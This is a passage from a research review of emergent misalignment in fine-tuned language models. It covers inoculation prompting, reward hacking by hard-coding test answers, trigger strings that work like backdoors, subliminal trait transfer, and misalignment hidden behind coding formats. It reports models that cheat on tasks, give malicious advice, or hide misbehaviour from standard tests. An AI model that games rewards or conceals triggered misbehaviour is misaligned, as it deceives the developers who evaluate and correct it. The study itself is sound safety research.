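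The meaning of the instruction strongly affects whether it prevents broad misalignment. When models were trained on insecure code, neither a meaningless string nor a placebo instruction that mentioned coding but not errors prevented it. Small differences in wording also mattered, and nobody has explained why. "You are malicious" brought the rate of misalignment almost to zero, while "You are evil" worked much less well.

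An accurate description in the training prompt can also weaken a hidden trigger. The group mixed 6,000 insecure examples whose requests contained an odd string with 6,000 secure ones whose requests did not. With ordinary training, the model was misaligned only when the string was present. Calling the assistant malicious in every training prompt did little to prevent this. Saying it was malicious only when the request contained "an unusual token" prevented most of the misalignment, although the instruction didn't identify the token or the poisoned examples.

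The clearest evidence that an instruction's meaning matters comes from an experiment that kept its words fixed and changed what they meant to the model. Researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in German when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers, all under "You are Alice", and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage and ran the same fine-tuning, the model answered in German as Bob too. Apparently, an instruction can keep a trained behaviour from spreading to other prompts only if the model already links the instruction to that behaviour. The method worked less well in a variant where Alice spoke in capitals, so the effect is not dependable.

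### Reward hacking

Inoculation prompting has spread mostly as a response to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for instance by writing a program that only returns the answers the tests expect. Developers can't always spot reward hacking in training, and models that learn it sometimes become broadly misaligned. An inoculation prompt tells the model during training that such hacks are acceptable.

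Wichers and colleagues tested the idea on programming problems with hard-coded solutions, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) repeated the task on three open-weight models of about 30 billion weights. After ordinary fine-tuning on hard-coded solutions, the models hard-coded 87% to 99% of new problems. With an inoculation prompt and some clean examples mixed in, they hard-coded 5% to 6%, and 60% to 67% of their programs were correct. The clean examples probably account for part of the improvement. When the researchers put the training instruction back, or a close variant of it, the hard-coding rate rose to between 76% and 81%. Gemma had hard-coded 97% of the time under that instruction before any fine-tuning, so its result is not very informative, but the other two models had started at 32% and 40%.

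MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested inoculation prompts in reinforcement learning on the company's own training environments. Dubiński and colleagues report that the prompts cut broad misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude. According to Africa and Holmes, the company used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a later study of reward hacking, similarly found that models that learned to hack under an inoculation prompt were about as well aligned as models that never learned to hack.

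*Shallow Beliefs* also tried to give the model the same reassurance without a prompt, by training it on synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with being a well-aligned assistant. The model then asserted this belief far more often, even in debate and under hostile questioning, and judged its own hacks less harshly. But the documents failed to inoculate it against broad misalignment. If the misalignment came simply from a model concluding that hackers are bad, the documents should have prevented it. The belief may have been too shallow to affect training, as the title suggests, or the instruction may need to be in the prompt during training.

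### Misbehaviour under other prompts

Tan and colleagues noticed that their inoculated insecure-code models became misaligned again when the test prompt told them they were evil. More surprisingly, the prompt "You write secure code" also brought back some misalignment. To investigate further, Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" instruction in April 2026. The copies gave misaligned answers under several prompts that ask for nothing bad, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". They did so most often under a prompt that encourages political incorrectness. The highest rates were around 31%. The original GPT-4.1 and copies trained on secure code did not respond to the harmless prompts this way.

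Another experiment used a dataset in which 90 answers match facts about Hitler's life without naming him. After ordinary training on it, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question had the same formatting as those examples. Of ten copies trained under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", nine almost never gave that name without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time when the instruction was included again. "When roleplaying, be funny!" could also trigger the behaviour, and so could "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training instruction. The prompt about being funny had no effect on some copies but made others give the name 90% of the time. With a second training instruction, about well-known people of the twentieth century, only very similar prompts triggered the behaviour, so which other prompts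 trigger it depends partly on how the training instruction is worded.

It is hard to guess from a prompt's text whether it will act as a trigger. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained small Qwen models on five kinds of bad advice under the "malicious, evil" instruction. The 7-billion-parameter versions gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction. Some of that rise comes from the models following the instruction, which asks for malice. The team then measured how similar many test prompts were to the training prompts, both in their text and in the model's activations just before it starts to answer. Similarity in activations predicted the strength of a trigger better, with a rank correlation of 0.89, against 0.67 for text. The finding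 is only a correlation from one family of models, but it would explain how a prompt about truthfulness can act like a prompt about evil. The fine-tuned model may represent the two similarly.

### Answers that the model would have given anyway

Anthropic's results look much better than these, possibly because the models trained on their own answers, as they do in reinforcement learning. This is called on-policy training. Most fine-tuning is off-policy, meaning it uses answers from another source. If a model already behaves badly under the instruction, training on its own bad answers should change it very little.

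To test this, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B answer the same 6,000 questions under an instruction to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. A model learns almost nothing from training on an exact sample of its own output, so they used an arbitrary rule to make the data slightly unusual, discarding every answer that contained a word beginning with "a". They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on each model's remaining answers, under the same instruction, and asked it the standard questions.

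With the training instruction in place, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own lies and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The copy trained on its own lies showed no misalignment when given a harmless variant of the instruction or one that asked for right answers, so training on its own answers stopped these other instructions from triggering misalignment. Using a model's own answers also reduced misalignment a good deal in DeepSeek-V3.1, but hardly at all in Qwen3-32B. In a further test of those two models, misalignment under the training instruction rose steadily with the training loss on the data, as expected if misalignment depends on how much the data requires the model to change.

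Another difference is that Anthropic's models write out their reasoning before they answer. The team trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong trivia answers that Qwen3-32B had written with its reasoning switched on. Under the training instruction, the rate of misaligned answers was 3.1% when the training data included the reasoning and 6.3% when the team had removed it, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run on answers that Qwen had written without reasoning. The team suggests that the reasoning works as a longer inoculation because it states the innocent purpose, that the user wants a wrong answer as part of a game. But most of the improvement remained when the reasoning was removed. Qwen's answers may differ when it reasons first, or the empty markers where the reasoning had been may have had an effect.

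Dubiński's team notes that when MacDiarmid's group at Anthropic rewrote the prompts of finished episodes to permit hacking, then fine-tuned on those episodes in the ordinary way, misalignment persisted, especially on agentic tasks. The 75% to 90% reduction in misalignment was measured without the training prompt, so it doesn't show how those models behave when given that prompt or a similar one.

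### Teaching the exception before post-training

Inoculation prompts rely on associations that the model already has. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to create the association first. During midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training, they trained an NVIDIA base model with 120 billion weights on about 300 million tokens of invented documents. In these documents, AI systems behave unsafely inside a quarantine mode, which is marked by a new token, and normally outside it. After general chat training, they fine-tuned the model on 18,447 examples of risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with a system prompt placing it in quarantine mode, and tested it without the token.

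The model with midtraining documents had a misalignment rate of 0.17 on questions unrelated to the advice, compared with 0.41 for a model trained with the same quarantine wording but without those documents. On new advice questions, the rates were 0.21 and 0.49. The rate on unrelated questions is an average over six tests, including StrongREJECT, so it mixes broad misalignment with lost refusals and isn't comparable with the 20% for insecure code. Ordinary inoculation prompting did about as well on unrelated questions and better on advice, without needing midtraining.

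A few words related to the training prompt undid most of the benefit.

| Training | System prompt at test time | Advice questions | Off-domain tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No midtraining | Standard | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Midtraining | Standard | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Midtraining | Mentions "sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Midtraining | Mentions "simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Midtraining | Mentions "quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |

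None of these prompts contains the special token, and before the risky-advice training none of them caused more than 2% misalignment. The method was also fragile in other ways. It failed on a 30-billion-weight model, gave mixed results on a 550-billion-weight model, and worked less well with more or fewer than 300 million tokens of documents.

The team also ran midtraining on harmless documents, including a set in which the AI in quarantine mode relates every question to baking. These models were on average about 13 percentage points less misaligned off-domain than the baseline, compared with about 20 for models trained on the documents about unsafe behaviour. On advice questions, the reductions were 9 and 32 points. Much of the off-domain reduction seems to come from telling a model that a special mode exists in which AIs behave differently, whatever the difference is. In reinforcement learning,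 the harmless documents failed to inoculate. The full mixture of unsafe documents kept misalignment near zero in every run of the simplest task, while ordinary inoculation prompting did not.

### Inference or cue

These results have two possible explanations. On the inference account, bad answers are weaker evidence that the assistant is malicious when an instruction asks for them, so the model has less reason to become malicious. On the cue account, the model still learns to be malicious but ties this to the instruction, so it looks well behaved when the instruction is absent.

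A model that misbehaves under "You are a malicious, evil assistant" may be obeying the prompt, or it may have learned to treat the prompt as a cue for misbehaviour. In the trivia experiment, the instruction demanded truthful, helpful answers to everything except trivia, yet the model gave malicious answers to the standard questions when given that instruction. A model that had only learned to follow the instruction would have answered them properly. The results with prompts of the opposite meaning are also hard to explain by inference, as is the protection from documents about baking. Africa and Holmes made the cue explicit. They taught a frozen model a new token that stood for the unwanted behaviour, used it as the whole training instruction, and deleted it before release. On their main tasks, models trained with an English instruction gave misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time when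 that instruction was typed back in, while models trained with the deleted token stayed at 8% or less. But in two of the three models, an attacker with access to the weights could find strings that brought much of the behaviour back, so the training had hidden it rather than prevented it.

The cue account does not easily explain why some instructions fail. A meaningless string that appears in every training prompt should work as a cue, and so should a placebo about coding, yet neither prevented broad misalignment. The quarantine wording had no effect without the documents that explained it, and Alice's name worked only after the model had linked it to German. Riché and Warncke (2026), whom Africa and Holmes cite, attribute part of the benefit to having any fixed prompt in training, but the method still worked when O'Brien's team randomly chose one of 64 paraphrases of its inoculation prompt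 for each example.

The inference and cue accounts fit together if an instruction's meaning determines how well it can serve as a cue. If an instruction already makes the bad answers likely, training changes the model little, and most of that change stays tied to the instruction and to prompts that the model represents similarly. On this view, the inference account explains which instructions work, and the cue account better describes the trained model. A developer who inoculates a model should expect it to retain the behaviour.

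The experiments show that bad answers spread less when the prompt makes them expected. Stating a purpose is only one way to do that, and the results don't show that the model has to infer malice. The same method separates Spanish from capital letters, where nobody's intentions are involved. The test proposed for the educational control, with innocent and hostile requests for the same insecure code, could separate the effect of implied intent from that of expectation if both requests made the code equally probable. If the resulting models then behaved equally well, implied intent would matter only because it makes the answers less surprising.

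One of Tan's side experiments fits neither account well. After training on number sequences written by an owl-loving model, a model named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time instead of 10%. A training instruction that expressed love of owls prevented this, and so did one that expressed hatred of owls, but one that expressed love of birds did not. Similarly, "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could act as a trigger. Part of the effect may therefore come from the words in an instruction, regardless of what it says about them.

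## Harmless-looking data that causes broad misalignment

Several researchers have fine-tuned models on examples that contain no vulnerable code, dangerous advice or harmful requests, and some of these models still gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. These results are evidence against the hypothesis that broad misalignment depends on the intent implied by the training data, which predicts that harmless data should not cause it, whatever its format. The results are not all equally strong evidence, because some of the datasets still hint at a bad character and others came from a model that was already misbehaving.

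### Numbers written under an "evil" instruction

Betley and colleagues made a dataset in which the user gives a few numbers and asks the assistant to continue the sequence. They generated the answers with GPT-4o, using a system prompt that told it to be "evil and misaligned". They then fine-tuned a model on the requests and answers without that system prompt. The 14,927 sequences often include numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911.

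Eight models trained on this data answered the eight standard questions in three forms, which Betley and colleagues describe in their supplement. The first form left the questions unchanged. The second added a request to answer only with between three and seven words, separated by commas. The third kept that request and put a few random numbers between 100 and 1,000 before the question. In this third form, a model might read the numbers 412, 907 and 288, then a question about what it would do as ruler of the world, then a request for exactly five words. The models gave more misaligned answers when the form more closely resembled the training prompts.

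The odd format alone does not produce misaligned answers, since the original GPT-4o gave none in any of the three forms. The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on sequences it had written with no system prompt, and on sequences it had written as a helpful assistant. These control models gave almost no misaligned answers in any form. Their data matched the evil numbers in format, subject and source, so the effect must come from how the evil instruction changed the numbers.

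Repeated use of 666 might suggest a sinister author, or the instruction could have left statistical traces that no reader would notice. The controls do not distinguish between these explanations, though removing the notorious numbers and training again would help. In either case, the assistant does nothing against the user, because continuing a sequence with 666 harms nobody.

According to the team's supplement, the best current explanation of broad misalignment is that models infer the malicious intention "behind the training dataset". This is broader than an assistant's intent towards its user. The evil numbers did have a malicious intention behind them, in the deleted system prompt, but the numbers were the fine-tuned model's only evidence of it.

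### Facts, tastes and toilet humour

The 90 facts about Hitler in the inoculation experiments come from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a 2025 paper by Betley and others on Owain Evans's team. In one of them, the assistant gives Wagner as its favourite composer. Qureshi writes in the introduction to an interview with Evans that the data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit. An auditor who read all 90 answers together might recognise Hitler, but those answers made up only 3% of the training set, and the rest was ordinary instructions and maths.

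All 90 questions asked for an answer in the same unusual format. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on this mixture and put the standard questions in that format, 11% of its answers were misaligned. Without the format, they found nothing unusual. The facts, such as a taste for Wagner, give no sign that the assistant wants to harm the user, but they point to a particular person, and the model seems to have associated that person with much more than those facts.

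The Hitler data point to a mass murderer, so misalignment is not very surprising. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, used much milder data. In each example, the user asks an open question about taste, and the assistant names music, architecture or an atmosphere that most people dislike. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 15.9% of the time on average. That is about a third of its rate after training on insecure code, but the assistant in the taste examples neither disobeys the user nor harms anyone.

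A control dataset that expressed popular tastes in the same contexts and just as forcefully caused notably less misalignment, so the effect depends on the kind of opinion. Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the assistant explained them at length or expressed them mildly, and the results held for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

Models made misaligned by training on medical disinformation, lies or reward hacking tended to prefer unpopular things when asked. Woodruff collected some of these preferences for the dataset, had Claude Sonnet 4 write more, and predicted that training on them would in turn make a model misaligned. The result is more persuasive because Woodruff predicted it from this link instead of explaining it afterwards.

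It is less clear what the model learns from the tastes. One reader of the post suggested that someone who names a widely mocked band with a smirk is trying to provoke, while someone who is embarrassed to admit liking it just likes the band. Another asked whether the fine-tuned model had learned to say evil things or only unpopular ones, since a judge might score both as misaligned on a question about gender roles. Training on embarrassed admissions, or on answers to users who ask for an unpopular favourite, would help to answer both readers. The current data suggest a contrary or disreputable persona, but only a strained reading would find ill intent towards the user in them.

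Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, took this further, partly as a joke. The 200 training examples give correct but scatological answers to harmless questions, such as "Dog poo" for something a person might find on a pavement. After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, occasionally produced answers that expressed a wish to hack into government systems or advised bored users to mix household cleaning products. Harmful answers were rare among the 200 that Bostock sampled for each question, and most answers got the judge's lowest harmfulness scores.

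Evans commented that fine-tuning alone can cause 1–2% misalignment on these questions even when the data is benign, so interpreting rare bad answers requires a control. Bostock added a control model, trained on ordinary answers to the same questions, and it gave fewer harmful replies. But the scatological data required a larger change to the model. Training loss started at about 6 for the scatological data and about 3 for the control, and both ended near 1. If these losses are averages per token, then before fine-tuning the model gave a typical token of the scatological answers a probability of about 1 in 400, and a typical token of the ordinary answers about 1 in 20.

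To test whether the size of the change caused the misalignment, another reader rewrote the answers in the language of non-dual mysticism, so that the excrement on the pavement is the same awareness as the person walking past. The loss started even higher, at about 7, but the fine-tuned model became less misaligned than Bostock's. These are single runs on a tiny dataset, so the evidence is weak, but they suggest that strange answers cause misalignment only when they are strange in a particular way. Coarse answers imply a crude or unruly speaker, the weakest hint of bad character in any of these datasets, and they had a correspondingly small effect.

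Reward hacking on harmless tasks comes closer to the original idea of intent. The essay *emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* describes how Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples in which the assistant cheats on poetry or simple coding tasks. The models then wrote fantasies about establishing dictatorships and encouraged harmful actions. The training examples contain nothing dangerous, but the assistant in them does what the user measured instead of what the user wanted, so a reader can infer petty dishonesty and bad faith.

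### Traits passed through unrelated data

All of these datasets give a reader something to infer, however faint, but the data used in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, does not. They had a "teacher" model with some trait produce data unrelated to the trait, filtered out any traces of it, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. Students of a misaligned teacher became misaligned after training on its numbers, code or written reasoning.

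Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured how much the data contribute and how much the teacher does. They made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct misaligned by training it on bad medical or sporting answers, and used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original model. In ordinary fine-tuning, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers. In off-policy distillation, it learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token in those answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and training minimises

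$$\sum_i \log\frac{s_i}{t_i},$$

where $s_i$ and $t_i$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the $i$-th token of the answer after reading the ones before it. If the student gives a word a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.1, that word adds about 1.1 to the loss, and training makes the student less inclined to use it. The student never sees a sentence that the teacher wrote.

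The students trained on two kinds of prompt: maths problems and varied everyday requests across 29 subjects. For ordinary fine-tuning and off-policy distillation, another model had removed misaligned answers from the everyday-request data. The table gives misalignment rates as percentages. The teachers' average rate was 83.3%, and the original model's was 6.7%.

| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
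|---|---|---|---|
| Varied requests | 57.6 | 71.5 | 67.2 |
| Maths problems | 25.6 | 31.8 | 24.5 |

The test questions ask for advice and critique on medicine and sport, so these rates are not comparable with the 20% for insecure code on the eight standard questions. The varied requests also include many for advice, where slightly bad answers may be more likely to pass the filter. This is much less likely in maths, and students trained on maths became much less misaligned, although they saw over six times as many examples. Their rates were still about four times the original model's.

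In another run, the teacher supervised the student on the correct reference answers to the maths problems. The student's misalignment rate was 21.8%, compared with 28.0% when the teacher had written the answers. The reference answers showed no ill intent or disreputable persona. The misalignment passed to the student through the teacher's probabilities, so an audit of the text would have missed it.

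Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where the student misbehaves and the data determine how much of the behaviour transfers. They tested this by pairing each teacher with its own answers and with another model's answers. A Qwen3-14B student whose teacher had learned to give bad medical tutoring misbehaved at an average rate of about 52%, whether it trained on that teacher's answers or on those of a model trained on bad sports summaries. With the sports-summary model as teacher, the average rate was 16.4% when the student trained on that model's answers and 12.8% when it trained on the medical tutor's.

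Subliminal learning shows that broad misalignment doesn't require any implied intent in the visible data. But the students copied misalignment that the teacher already had, so the experiments do little to explain why insecure code or ugly tastes create it in a well-behaved model. They matter most for interpreting the evil numbers, which GPT-4o generated and was then trained on. Woodruff's data, by contrast, passed on only a preselected set of tastes, in text that another company's model wrote without being told to misbehave.

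### Questions that ask for code

Format clearly affected the evil-numbers models, and it affects models trained on insecure code in the same way. Betley and colleagues added "Answer with a JSON" to the system prompt and, in a separate test, asked for each answer as a Python string. Both changes significantly raised the misalignment rate of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code. The Python format raised the rate in every insecure-code model they tried, including some that had seemed unaffected when asked the ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues report that prompts evoking the coding context raised GPT-4o's rate from 20% to 65%.

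The questions in these tests are still about husbands, boredom and world government, so the coding format brings out malicious answers on subjects unrelated to code. It brings out misalignment that fine-tuning has already caused, rather than simply confusing the model. Models fine-tuned on secure code also learned to answer in code, but they gave almost no misaligned answers when the standard questions came inside coding templates.

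Finding no misalignment with ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe. The models that looked unaffected until someone asked for a Python string would have passed the usual test.

### Mixing bad data with good

Diluting the bad examples with harmless ones might prevent broad misalignment. In an OpenAI study that Betley and colleagues cite, insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the training data before broad misalignment appeared. Dubiński's team checked whether dilution removes the misalignment or whether it still appears on prompts that resemble the bad examples.

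In the poisoned-recipe experiment, every poisoned dish contains fish or seafood and none of the safe ones do, which makes the two as easy as possible to separate. With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to any of the generic standard questions. The highest rate the team highlights was 8.7%, for a question about boredom on a fishing trip. The rate was 4.3% for a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about a seafood dinner party with historical figures. These rates are based on few misaligned answers, since the team sampled 100 answers per question, but misalignment rose with the share of poisoned recipes and also appeared in GPT-4.1. On TruthfulQA, without any mention of fish, the model scored as well as the original, whereas models with ordinary broad misalignment do worse.

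Every answer in this dataset has the same form. The poisoned recipes differ from the others in topic and in what they imply about the cook, and the model's malicious behavior depended on the topic.

The training loss may explain this. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a general misaligned solution is more stable and more efficient for a model to learn than one confined to the training task. That would explain why training on insecure code alone causes such broad misalignment. But a generally malicious model would assign lower probability to the safe recipes, which would raise its loss on each one. With enough harmless examples, the lowest-loss solution may be to misbehave only around fish.

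In a more realistic test, the team mixed insecure code with ordinary chat, which consisted of requests from a public collection and helpful answers written by GPT-4.1. They then asked the standard questions both in the usual way and with a system prompt containing instructions to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string. The table shows the misalignment rates as percentages, averaged over at least three runs.

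| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Usual questions | Answer as a Python string |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

GPT-4o appeared aligned on ordinary questions after fine-tuning on a mix of 10% ordinary chat and 90% insecure code. The chat data apparently teaches the model to answer ordinary questions normally but has little effect on its answers to questions that look like code. Under the coding prompt, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers barely changed as the share of insecure code rose from 20% to 90%, so most of the hidden misalignment was already present at 20%. The abstract reports that some remained even at 5%.

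The averages hide odd results on single questions. On the question that offers to grant the model one wish, GPT-4o's misalignment under the coding prompt peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code, then fell as the share rose. The pattern persisted when the team trained extra copies. Nobody has a good explanation, and a simple dilution model, in which bad data counts in proportion to its share, does not predict it.

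### Training on good data afterwards

The same team also trained models on insecure code first and then on harmless chat. After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. Under the coding prompt the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, which is about ten misaligned answers over three models and eight questions. In the checkpoint that the team examined most closely, the misaligned answers came from two of the questions. Dubiński and colleagues present this as another case of hidden misalignment, and it is, but on a much smaller scale than when the chat was mixed with the code, which left a rate of 22.3% or more.

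The two methods are not exactly comparable, because the amounts of chat and code differ. Still, this evidence favors training on the good data last. When good and bad data are in the same run, the model can learn both habits and a cue for switching between them. Later training on chat alone does not reinforce the bad habit, although it does not directly correct that habit in code.

Askin's team also found that misalignment is easier to remove than to cause. They took models with narrow bad training and fine-tuned them on one kind of aligned answer, such as good financial summaries. Nearly every kind brought misalignment close to zero on their broad test set, whatever kind of bad data had caused it. The test set covers many subjects but wasn't designed to imitate the original training prompts, so it could miss remaining misalignment like that found with the Python string.

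A more realistic case suggests that much of the misalignment can remain after safety training. In Anthropic's reward hacking experiments, as summarised by Dubiński's team, safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment on chat-like tests. But up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks with tools.

### Topic and task

Surface distribution covers several properties, and the recipe, number and code experiments do not show which of them spreads misalignment furthest. Askin's team separated a prompt's topic from its task, meaning what the prompt asks the model to do. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) and made a dataset of aligned and misaligned answers for each of the 12 pairs. They then fine-tuned a model on the misaligned answers for one pair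 and tested it on all the others.

Misalignment carried over more strongly to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. For example, a Qwen2.5-14B model trained on bad medical tutoring would probably misbehave more as a finance tutor than as a critic of medical texts. Advice and tutoring carried over strongly to each other, possibly because both let the model tell the user what to do. This fits the earlier finding that training a model on bad advice in one field makes it misbehave in others, at rates of up to 40% in the studies that Betley's group cites.

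Tasks differ in the form of their answers, since a summary looks different from a piece of advice, and in how much opportunity they give a model to answer harmfully. The team had a judge model rate how much room each prompt leaves for a coherent but harmful answer, and prompts with more room had higher misalignment rates. Even a malicious model has little opportunity to do harm when summarising a page of mathematics. Some of the difference in misalignment between tasks may therefore reflect what the tests could detect rather than what the model had learned.

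A synthetic experiment avoids that problem by using data with no meaning. The team trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences in which every task has two valid answers, such as the first or last step of a sequence. They labelled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither is harmful. They trained the model to prefer "aligned" answers in every cell, then fine-tuned it on "misaligned" answers in a single cell. The preference for "misaligned" answers spread to other cells, again more to those with a similar task than to those with a similar topic. It also spread further for tasks that the model had learned well.

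So a trained preference can spread across a task even when there is no intent or persona for the model to infer. In this artificial setting, however, changing the task sharply reduced the spread, even between similar topics. The effects of training on insecure code spread much further, to questions about marriage and philosophy. Shared computation within a task may explain why a model trained to tutor badly in one subject does so in every subject, but it doesn't readily explain why a model trained to hide vulnerabilities in code starts recommending hitmen.

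### Intent, persona and where misalignment shows

Silent insecure code, cheating on harmless tasks, and a liking for widely disliked music or ugly buildings all make a certain kind of speaker more likely. "Implied persona" therefore describes what these data share better than "intent" does. Intent fits the insecure code and the cheating, where the assistant works against the user, but not the unusual tastes, where it answers the question it got. Intent is still one strong clue to the persona, among others. Someone who hides a security hole in a stranger's program is probably untrustworthy elsewhere, while a taste for widely disliked music is weaker evidence of that, which fits the smaller misalignment rate. According to Qureshi, a model in OpenAI's replication of the insecure-code study wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

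The drawback of the wider name is that almost any dataset suggests some disreputable character if one looks for it after the model has misbehaved, so the persona account can explain any result afterwards without having predicted it. Woodruff's experiment avoids this problem because the tastes came from misaligned models before the training. Similarly, judges could rate many harmless datasets before training for the character they suggest, and researchers could then check whether the ratings predict misalignment rates better than the starting loss does. Even if they did, the persona account would not cover subliminal learning, where the text suggests no character at all.

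Ordinary answers seldom cause broad misalignment. For 12 of the 13 datasets in their benchmark, Domingues and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts with aligned answers, and misalignment in these controls was close to zero. Together with the results for harmless numbers and popular tastes, these controls show that a dataset's format and topic alone do not make a model malicious.

Surface form has much more influence on where misalignment shows. Models trained on evil numbers misbehave most when a question looks like a number task, and those trained on diluted insecure code misbehave mainly when the answer has to look like code. But form also affects the amount of misalignment. Maths passed on less of a teacher's misalignment than everyday requests did, and Qwen3-14B students whose teachers had learned bad tutoring were far more misaligned than those whose teachers had learned bad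 summarising (56.8% against 20.5% under off-policy distillation). The second difference may not be due to form alone, because a misleading summary also implies less malice than dangerous tutoring.

A cleaner test would copy the list experiment on refusals. Researchers would rewrite one set of bad answers as prose, as lists and as JSON, keeping the content the same, and fine-tune a model on each version. They would then ask every model the standard questions in all three formats and in a neutral one. If format affects only the formats in which misalignment appears, each model should be most misaligned in the format it was trained on, and total misalignment across formats should be about equal for all the models.

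## Refusal and broad misalignment measured side by side

Papers that study either weakened refusals or broad misalignment usually test the other briefly or not at all. They also use different models, judges and training settings, so their results can differ for many reasons. Two 2026 studies remove some of these differences by running one procedure on many models and scoring both refusals and malicious answers.

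### Eight models and thirteen datasets

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE and applied it to eight open-weight models with between 4 and 70 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 13 datasets chosen because they cause broad misalignment, for 104 runs in total. One is the insecure-code dataset, and most of the others give bad answers to questions on subjects such as car repair, careers, law and medicine. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the team also trained a control on the same questions with aligned answers. The insecure-code dataset shares fewer than 5% of its prompts with its secure-code control.

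The test has 3,202 prompts from public benchmarks and covers eight behaviours: abuse, hostility to humans, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two judge models score the responses, using separate instructions for each behaviour. When testing a model, the team left out all prompts on the subject of its training data, so a model trained on insecure code was not asked for malware.

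If $r_b$ is the share of answers that show behaviour $b$ before fine-tuning and $r_b'$ the share afterwards, the shift is

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b' - r_b}{1 - r_b}.$$

A behaviour's shift is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if every answer now shows the behaviour. A model that goes from 70% to 82% deceptive answers has a shift of 0.12/0.30 = 0.40, while one that goes from 0% to 12% abusive answers has a shift of only 0.12. The aggregate is the plain average of the behaviour shifts. Google's Gemma-4-31B changed roughly as in the deception example, and deception accounts for about two thirds of its small aggregate.

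The table shows each model's average results over the 13 datasets. The last two columns are changes in percentage points. Capability covers science questions, school maths and following instructions.

| Model | Aggregate shift | Dangerous-content shift | Refusal rate | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.643 | −6.3 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.275 | −4.1 | −1.7 |
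| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.172 | −2.8 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.083 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.105 | +3.8 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.088 | −1.6 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.032 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

Misalignment varied widely between models, while refusal rates barely changed. The two Gemma-3 models refused slightly more often after training on bad answers, yet they became clearly more misaligned. Some of Ministral's large shift may reflect lost competence, since its capability also fell by nearly seven points. The null result for Qwen3.8-27B may be due more to the training method than to the model. The model has two kinds of layers, and LoRA changed the part that mixes information between tokens in only 16 of the 64.

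The 104 benign control runs had an average aggregate shift of −0.023, compared with 0.233 for the runs on bad answers. On dangerous content alone, the averages were −0.016 for the controls and 0.175 for the bad-answer runs. The largest control shift was 0.275, for Ministral trained on secure code; no other control exceeded 0.090. Because that control has different prompts from the insecure code, the team thinks fine-tuning on code in general may explain part of Ministral's shift. According to the paper's main text, each control shares the random seed of its paired run, but according to the appendix, the seeds differ. This discrepancy matters little, because the average gap is about 0.26 over 104 pairs.

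### What the refusal figure leaves out

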